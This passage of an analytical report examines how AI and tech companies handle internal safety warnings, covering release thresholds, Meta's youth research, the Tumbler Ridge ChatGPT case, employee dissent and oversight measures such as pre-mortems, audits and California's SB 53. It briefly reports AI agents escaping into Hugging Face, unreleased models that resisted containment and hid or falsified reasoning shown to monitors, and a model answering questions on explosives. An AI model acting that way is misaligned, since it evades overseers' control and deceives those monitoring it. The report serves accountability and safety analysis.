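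| Unchanged at launch, reversed after release | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers felt that its behaviour was off |

Thresholds seem to affect release decisions. Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra came close to or crossed published thresholds, and Jain's comment suggests that OpenAI had at least an internal standard for GPT-6.1 Astra. The GPT-4o testers had no similar standard to appeal to. But companies set thresholds for dangers they know how to measure, so these cases can't show whether the threshold or the measurement influenced the decisions.

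The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably contributed to the two Astra decisions, which followed within about ten weeks. Politicians were also paying attention. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But such an incident isn't always necessary, since Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Opus 4 without one.

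A company can make a change more easily when it has little to lose, but it does not always do so. OpenAI had very little to lose by postponing the GPT-4o update and released it anyway. Some of the changes were expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Yet its delays never kept customers waiting long for a model or its successor. The open-weight model came out within weeks of its postponement, GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the first warning, and GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the cancellation.

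The table may overstate how often companies act on warnings, because companies choose what to publish. Suppose AI companies receive 40 serious internal warnings before launches. They change 10 of those launches and announce 8 of the changes, because doing so makes them look responsible. The other 30 launches go ahead as planned, and the public hears about only 2 of those warnings, after something goes wrong. Anyone relying on the public record would conclude that companies heed 80% of warnings, when the true figure is 25%. OpenAI disclosed the GPT-4o testers' doubts after the update failed visibly, and might never have mentioned them if users had found the model only a little too friendly.

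### Weaker promises to pause

In July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the reviewers calling this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

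Several of the seven reviewers are prominent critics of the companies, and their grades rely mostly on public documents. The grades therefore involve a lot of judgment, but anyone can check a change in a published commitment by comparing versions. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version instead requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which leaves more to the company's judgment.

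The companies' main reason is competition. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it similarly argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

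A rival's carelessness is a better excuse for relaxing safeguards against misuse than for tolerating a model that exceeds its instructions. If criminals can already use a rival's model to attack a hospital, they gain little from a second model that is equally good at hacking. But each model could also cause harm by acting without permission. If two models each have an independent 4% chance of causing a disaster in this way, releasing the second raises the total risk from 4% to 7.8%. And if every company relaxes its rules when a rival does, each can end up citing the others to justify its decision.

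Competition was intense when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios reported that in August OpenAI had slowed some of its work, Anthropic had said it did not need to, and both companies were preparing for expected share offerings. At launch, OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

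None of this proves that OpenAI released Astra sooner because of Anthropic. OpenAI had weakened its commitment to pause, yet it delayed Astra and cancelled the next version within weeks. Its framework still required safeguards for a Critical model, which helped slow Astra down. But OpenAI also decides when those safeguards are good enough. Outsiders could check that decision more easily if the company published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, including any disagreement, alongside its leaders' decision.

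## Internal documents and employees' testimony

AI companies rarely publish their internal disagreements, so outsiders usually learn about them from leaked documents, lawsuits and employees who talk to reporters. But someone selected each document or account for release, often to support a complaint.

A single genuine document can prove that a hazard was known, because it only has to show that one person had real evidence of it. Proving that managers discounted the hazard requires comparing the weight they gave it with all the evidence they had, including the documents that nobody leaked.

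### What Instagram's researchers asked teenagers

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a product manager leaving Facebook (now Meta), copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the US financial regulator, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. Some described research on how the company's Instagram app affected teenagers. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

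Researchers had asked teenagers about 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety. Those who had recently had one of these problems said whether Instagram had made it better or worse, or had done neither. Of the girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. The slide overstated the finding because it left out that these girls already had the problem. If half of all girls had it, those who said Instagram made it worse would be 16% of all girls.

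Meta replied that the press had taken the findings out of context. It said that on the other 11 problems, more of the affected girls thought Instagram had helped than thought it had hurt, and that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. Meta was right about the missing context, but a benefit to most users does not cancel a harm to others. The survey's bigger weakness is that it recorded what teenagers blamed for their feelings, and they may have been wrong.

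Staff proposed several changes to Instagram. Teenagers had said that counts of "likes" made them anxious, so Instagram tested hiding the counts and found no change in overall well-being. Executives told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that the press and parents would still see hiding the counts as a sign that the company cared. In 2021, Instagram let users hide them. Researchers also suggested showing people fewer celebrity posts about fashion and beauty, and a colleague asked in response whether Instagram wasn't mostly about such posts.

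According to court filings unsealed in 2023, Zuckerberg rejected a proposal in 2020 to ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, citing demand for them and saying he had seen no data that they did harm. This put the burden of proof on the staff who wanted the ban, as it had been on the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch the night before. Meta has said that it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

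Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13 about two weeks after the Wall Street Journal's first article on the company's research into Instagram's effects on teenagers. Facebook had had some of that research for more than a year, so publicity probably did more than the findings to prompt the pause.

Haugen's documents are better evidence than her views on executives' motives. The company pointed out that she had never attended a decision meeting with its top executives and had not worked on the research on teenagers.

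### The study that Meta stopped

In November 2025, unsealed filings by American school districts suing Meta described Project Mercury, in which Meta's scientists and the survey company Nielsen measured the effect of giving up Facebook. According to Carrier Management (2025), internal documents showed that people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts say Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the results.

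Experiments that change what people do give better evidence of a cause than asking people what they blame. But people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and may report feeling better because they expected to. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped its study of the effects of giving up Facebook because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). At least one of the researchers disagreed and argued internally that the study had found a causal effect on social comparison, TechSpot reports. Staff also compared Meta's handling of the data to the tobacco industry's.

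Outside research makes the result believable. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks reported slightly better well-being (about 0.09 standard deviations). This effect is small for one person but could matter across billions of users. If Meta thought its own method was poor, it could have repeated the study with a better one.

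Project Mercury studied Facebook, so it provides little evidence about Instagram. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) carries a notice that Reuters corrected the story by removing references to Instagram from the opening. According to TechSpot, the districts' complaint makes the more serious allegation that Meta withheld the results from Congress and maintained that it had no definitive evidence of harm to teenage users. A one-week study of Facebook would not have been definitive evidence about teenagers, so Meta's answer could have been literally true while omitting something Congress would have wanted to know.

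Meta said the quotations in the filings were cherry-picked. If a company runs 50 studies and ten find harm, opposing lawyers will quote those ten and the company will quote the other 40, but the right conclusion depends on which studies were done well.

### How the 2026 trials ended

A jury's verdict is better evidence than a complaint because jurors hear from both sides. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services (Ortutay and Yu, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). A day later, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July (AP, 2026).

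In August, the New Mexico judge added $567 million, mostly to pay for treatment for young people. This brought the New Mexico total to $942 million, about six days of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta said it would appeal and that the claims against it misrepresented the facts. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, more than three months' profit, and to strengthen its protections for children. The agreement ended another trial and settled claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

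Jurors in a civil case usually decide whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, not how much Instagram affects the average teenager. A settlement is even weaker evidence. If Meta had seen a 30% chance of losing $60 billion, its expected loss would have been $18 billion, so paying $17 billion to settle would have made sense even though it expected to win.

### The ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge

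In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

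OpenAI confirmed to AP (2026) that it had considered a referral to the police. It reported users only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

"Credible" is meant to exclude fiction and fantasy, and "imminent" to exclude a plan with no date. The attack came eight months later, so the reviewers may have been right that it was not imminent in June. The threshold may be more at fault than the reviewers, because someone who plans slowly does not meet it until the planning is nearly done. Banning the account also made it harder for OpenAI to notice when the user was nearing that point. The user opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

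OpenAI has since changed the rule. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the criteria were now more flexible, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police. O'Leary added that the company had begun working on the new criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If they were in force before the shooting, rechecking accounts banned under the old rule might have identified this one again, but O'Leary does not mention any such check.

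The employees who wanted to call the police said so before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot explain their concern. But it is unclear how unusual their advice was. Suppose staff recommend a referral in 500 cases a year and one of those users later kills someone. Following the advice every time might save lives, but it would also mean reporting 499 other people to the police for what they had typed. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued in an op-ed, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), that companies should be more open about their rules rather than report more users.

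The police had visited the teenager's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). OpenAI had the teenager's conversations with ChatGPT but did not know this history. As in the experiments on groups whose members each hold different facts, the danger would have been clearest to someone who had both. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack if they had seen the conversations.

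### Who made the decision

Victims and their families have sued OpenAI, and the two sides disagree about who rejected the referral. Complaints filed in September allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat and were overruled by its global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy and is led by Chris Lehane (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One plaintiff alleged that Lehane or someone under him made the decision "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but cannot yet prove.

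Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. In December, OpenAI also denied that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Altman had apologised to the town in April for the failure to alert the police (Fortune, 2026), but his apology does not show who made that decision.

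A separate lawsuit by the province of British Columbia also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province relied on whistleblowers who had spoken to the Wall Street Journal, so its lawsuit is not independent confirmation.

The plaintiffs also quote conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to encourage the attack. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively, and says the model refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs say it treated more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying guns as routine. Both could be right, because a model that refused 1,800 dangerous requests could still have answered 100 others, a refusal rate of about 95%. A judge ruled on 3 December that most of the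 conversations could become public, which should make it easier to check what each side selected.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have the kind of duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens someone. Even if the court agrees, its ruling would not settle whether OpenAI gave its employees' warning enough weight.

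### Two open letters

Some employees of AI companies have tried to make their warnings harder to dismiss by issuing them jointly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect people who went public after other channels had failed.

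A few weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms. The four signatories of the letter who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, which suggests they thought signing was risky.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Senior leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI signed too.

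The letters asked for different things, so the increase from 13 names to more than 1,100 does not measure how much alarm grew. The 2024 signatories criticised their employers, while the 2026 signatories asked a government to help all the companies at once. Someone could have signed *Pacing the Frontier* because she thought her own company should stop immediately, or because she thought the danger was small but wanted the option to slow down. Someone who did not sign might have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter.

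### Doubts about unreleased models

Anonymous interviews can reveal disagreements that employees would not put in a public letter. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for the news site Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were hard to contain or control in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

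Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems were fixable. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. People with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Anthropic's point about internal models is sound, since OpenAI never planned to release the prototype most responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

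More than two dozen sources are enough to show the debate is real, but not that "many" employees share these doubts. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and 1% were this worried, a reporter could still find 100 people to interview. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. Since the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many test models themselves and how many heard about the results from colleagues.

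Part of the Axios sources' account matches OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. This makes their account more plausible but does not confirm it, because the sources described unreleased models and their claims went further than OpenAI's finding.

The complaint that executives are out of touch is harder to assess. An executive who has read every test result may still seem out of touch to a researcher who interprets the results differently or would accept less risk. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders have also warned publicly about the dangers. A list of the models that staff advised against releasing, and what executives did in each case, would be better evidence.

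### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

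The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had invited to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

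Both sides connect the dismissals with sharing information. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing useful safety work, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because the work was inconvenient. An independent reviewer could test this by comparing what the researchers shared with what OpenAI allowed, and by checking how the company treated employees who shared similar information for commercial reasons. OpenAI has not published these details, and may have legal reasons not to.

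The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI wrote in their letter that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They addressed it to several oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations on releases, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three are well placed to know how their former colleagues feel, but they have a grievance, and people who still feel free to disagree had less reason to contact them.

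Even justified dismissals can discourage colleagues from speaking up, because they may not know which rule the three employees broke. If ten employees know about a hazard and the dismissals cut each one's chance of reporting it from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 97% to 65%. OpenAI could check for this effect by comparing the number of written objections before and after October, adjusted for the number of risky decisions in each period.

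### Where employees and companies agree

Companies' admissions are valuable evidence because they have little reason to invent facts that make them look worse. In these cases, the companies usually accept part of what their critics allege:

| Case | What both sides accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram research | Some girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies | How much harm it does, and whether Meta did enough |
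| Project Mercury | Meta ran the study and stopped it | Whether the method was sound, and why it stopped |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI considered telling the police and did not | Who decided, and whether reputation mattered |
| Unreleased models | The risks may require slower releases | Whether executives take them seriously enough |
| OpenAI's dismissals | OpenAI cited the handling of sensitive information | Whether the three did anything wrong, and the real motive |

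The disputes are mostly about motives and how much weight the evidence deserved. This also applies to the employees' emails before the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored those tests.

Leaks and testimony have been more useful for showing that someone had raised a concern than for explaining why managers carried on. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the most useful evidence would be what the reviewers and managers wrote in June 2025. Notes weighing the user's privacy against the chance of an attack would support OpenAI's account, while notes about bad publicity would support the plaintiffs'.

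## Tests of measures that keep hazards in view

Written reasons help outsiders judge a decision afterwards, but they don't stop a dangerous launch. Organisations have tried several measures that might stop one, each aimed at a different point between noticing a hazard and acting on it. Researchers have mostly judged these measures by outcomes that are easier to observe than accidents, such as how many risks a team lists.

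### Imagining that the project has failed

In a pre-mortem, a team with a new plan imagines that the project has failed badly and explains why. Gary Klein, an American psychologist, popularised the method in 2007. Team members first write down reasons alone, including any they would normally leave out to be polite. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have read them all. The manager uses the list to improve the plan.

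A premortem should help people notice and report hazards, because finding fault with the plan becomes the task. Collins retells Klein's example of a military software project in *The premortem*. A team member who had said nothing until then revealed that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it.

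In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that a future event had already happened ("prospective hindsight") gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. By that measure, a team might list thirteen reasons instead of ten, but the extra three could all be wrong because, according to Collins, the experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons. The result is the source of a popular claim that pre-mortems improve forecasts by 30%. Harvard Business Review's *Performing a Project Premortem* describes it as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", and Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* describes it as a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes".

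Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others held a pre-mortem. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, found that the pre-mortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible. The pre-mortem teams were also better at identifying the surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the scenario was based.

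The benefit of a pre-mortem may come largely from asking people about failure at all. In Peabody's 2017 thesis, *Improving Planning*, 52 army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises after a pre-mortem than after the standard military review, without taking longer. Peabody also compared the pre-mortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. One experiment found no clear difference in the number of reasons people gave, but another favoured the pre-mortem.

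Pre-mortems also lower people's confidence in a plan. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a large drop among students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. A drop helps only if people were already overconfident. If a pre-mortem lowers a director's confidence in a safe ferry and a dangerous one by ten points each, he is no better at telling them apart. The drop may also be temporary. In a 2010 experiment with 178 students, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group after the students thought of solutions, even though nobody had put them into practice.

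There is less evidence that pre-mortems change what people do. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams through a year-long project. On average, each team thought of 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was a common worry, yet few teams simplified their designs. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results or tried to reach goals of their own. Those who did a pre-mortem were less confident, but tended to blame the imagined failure on things they could not control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

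In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe how a team of six spent only about an hour and a half on two pre-mortems and came up with 15 solutions that none of them had considered before. Bettin and colleagues warn that a pre-mortem can miss risks, so in dangerous industries it should only supplement more systematic methods.

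A frank list of reasons for failure can also be embarrassing. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about pre-mortems in government, warn that the results may leak and weaken support for a strategy. They add that participants may water the plan down or delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. They therefore held theirs quietly and kept no written record. That avoids leaks, but nobody can later check what the participants knew. A company that expects lawsuits has the same reason to avoid written records.

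### Appointing someone to disagree

A devil's advocate argues against a plan regardless of their own opinion of it. The aim is to improve how a group ranks its concerns by making it defend a choice that everyone would otherwise have accepted. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) by comparing groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups that had one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of the others.

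One possible reason is that an assigned objection is not in itself evidence that a plan is dangerous. Suppose one launch in ten is dangerous, and an engineer objects to 60% of the dangerous launches and 5% of the safe ones. When she objects, the chance that the launch is dangerous rises from 10% to 57%. A devil's advocate objects to every launch, so the chance stays at 10% unless the arguments contain new information. Colleagues can also dismiss those arguments as part of the role.

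A company can't appoint a sincere dissenter the way it appoints a devil's advocate, because it doesn't know beforehand who will disagree, but it can avoid driving such people out. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers. This seems sensible, but colleagues learn to expect objections from someone who criticises everything, which is also the problem with a devil's advocate.

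Roger Boisjoly's objections were also sincere, but his managers heard him out and still recommended launching Challenger. A dissenter can usually only talk, whereas the safety lead who improved the work of AI agent teams had authority to change any file.

### Separating reports from punishment

Confidential reporting is meant to get a warning from the person who noticed a hazard to someone who can use it. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System does this partly by sending reports to NASA, which has no power over a pilot's licence, instead of to the agency that punishes pilots. The pilot's name is on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for details, then remove the strip, stamp it with the date and send it back to the pilot.

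If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the pilot can produce the strip to prove they reported it. The FAA may still record the violation, but it generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The system clearly gets pilots to report, but the evidence that it prevents accidents is much weaker. Reports rose tenfold between 1983 and 1991 with no clear change in accident rates, although accidents were already rare and much else in aviation was changing. Tracing individual reports to the changes they caused would provide more convincing evidence. In the case of the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, the information never reached anyone who would act on it. Confidentiality makes pilots more willing to report, but the FAA still has to act on the reports.

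AI incidents are harder to report usefully. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning. For example, one agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. A report with only that information would not show whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, lacked information about the computer or followed a malicious command hidden in a web page. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log what agents do, keep details of the system and its tools, and give investigators access to these records on request.

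Anonymity is also harder to achieve in frontier AI than in aviation. Thousands of American pilots could have written a report about a bad approach to a busy airport, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. An account of agents that built a message board inside a package service would identify the company, and probably the team, even with every name removed.

### Deciding in advance what stops a launch

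A warning that reaches the right person can still be overruled, especially if the decision is reviewed repeatedly. Suppose a company reviews a doubtful launch every week for six weeks, and those who want to go ahead have a 20% chance of winning each time. A refusal lasts only until the next meeting, but an approval ends the discussion, so the chance that the launch is approved within the six weeks is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%.

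A threshold agreed beforehand is meant to fix this last step. In January, before it has sold any tickets, the ferry company could decide that the ship will not sail if more than one battery cell in 100 swells. When the June tests show that one in 40 does, the director can't simply say that the risk seems acceptable. He has to find fault with the test or openly break a rule that he signed when he had less to lose.

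The rule is weak if the person it constrains also decides whether it applies, because he can call the swelling cosmetic. Someone outside the product team, with a different boss and no bonus for an early launch, should make that judgment and have the power to stop the launch. After the Challenger accident, NASA's safety office lacked this independence.

AI companies leave much of this power with their executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse those decisions. On commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short, no company scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system under some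 conditions.

Companies can also rewrite the rules. The researchers compared versions of two frameworks that changed during their study:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A threshold for AI that substantially speeds it up from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Named the internal councils involved in oversight | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
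| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| xAI | Committed to having outsiders test its safeguards | May show outsiders unredacted versions of its publications |

xAI's draft framework also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the ones in the draft. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. This timing does not establish why xAI removed them, and a company may have good reason to drop a threshold that it set badly. But a change that comes after the result, without an explanation, is hard to distinguish from losing the argument and moving the line. Anthropic at least published its reasoning at length when it gave up its promise to pause on its own.

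A drawback of firm thresholds is that tests raise false alarms. Suppose 10 launches in 200 are dangerous, and a test stops 8 of those but also 19 of the 190 safe ones. About 70% of the stops are then mistakes. If each stop costs $20 million, the company spends $540 million on them. That is worth paying if each dangerous launch would have done $500 million of harm, since the stops prevent $4 billion of it. If the harm were only $50 million per launch, the test would cost more than it saved. Staff who have seen 19 safe launches delayed may also start looking for ways around the test, even if it saves money overall.

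### Auditors who report to the board

An internal auditor could check whether the other measures work in practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that AI companies set up an internal audit department, as banks and listed companies already do as standard. Its head reports directly to the board, so a manager who ignored a warning does not control what the board learns about it.

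Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decisions. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it needs scarce experts and can delay a release, and its findings go out of date quickly. An audit of decisions is cheaper and its findings last longer, but it can miss what is happening in the technology itself. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, kept risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but still failed to patch the known weakness that attackers used in 2017.

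Keeping audits in step with model releases is also difficult. High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, but major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. More frequent audits take time from the people who do the safety work and can lead to "assurance fatigue". Gomez and colleagues suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected problems, but even these would take about half the time between releases.

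Audits also depend on how much the auditors can see. An in-house team can examine secret material, but outsiders may feel that the company is judging itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company may be unwilling to show it everything. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

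The paper proposes this design but does not test it at an AI company. Audit findings can go unresolved like any other warning, as supervisors' findings did at Silicon Valley Bank.

### What a framework's score measures

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%, so stronger promises are possible.

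Eight companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. The researchers scored what each company's written framework said and did not interview or observe staff, so a low score does not show that staff ignore risk. A company with excellent habits would get zero if its framework never mentioned them. NVIDIA got 75%, partly for promising regular safety drills, and xAI got 50% for writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

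Companies can also fail to keep written promises. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its tests. The researchers acknowledge that a score does not show whether a company keeps its promises, or whether a promised process is any good. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced.

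The scores still help show which commitments outsiders could hold a company to. For example, all twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Testing whether a high score predicts careful conduct would require comparing the scores with later decisions, such as how often each company delayed a launch after a bad test, and twelve companies would be a small sample for that comparison.

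### California's law and the EU's code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use internally, and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. The law applies its strictest rules to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which take in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Such a fine would rarely outweigh the value of launching early, although the bad publicity might.

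The law also forbids retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This would help with the fear, common in surveys, that a report will be ignored. But the protection against retaliation covers only staff whose job is to deal with such risks, so an engineer in another role who discovers one may have to rely on more general laws.

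Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Most categories of incident require that someone has already been harmed. An escape that injured nobody, like the one into Hugging Face, would have to fit a narrower category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Many near misses, which would be the most useful incidents to learn from, therefore do not have to be reported.

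The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers more of how a company is run. Signing it is voluntary, but is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to say who is responsible for managing severe risks, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must also assign someone to assess whether the whole process is adequate and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify whether that person should be an employee or an outsider.

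So far, the visible effects are mostly in companies' published documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and SaferAI's researchers judged it less comprehensive than the company's existing one. A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises may also encourage vaguer promises. xAI switched from "would" to "may" before the law passed, but the law gives other companies a reason to do the same.

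Kroll and colleagues warn that staff can start doing risk management for its own sake, without reducing any risk. The EU code could encourage this too, because it treats active use of internal reporting channels as one sign of a healthy culture. A company could meet that standard by prompting staff to file hundreds of trivial reports. A regulator would learn more by picking twenty serious reports at random and asking what the company did about each.
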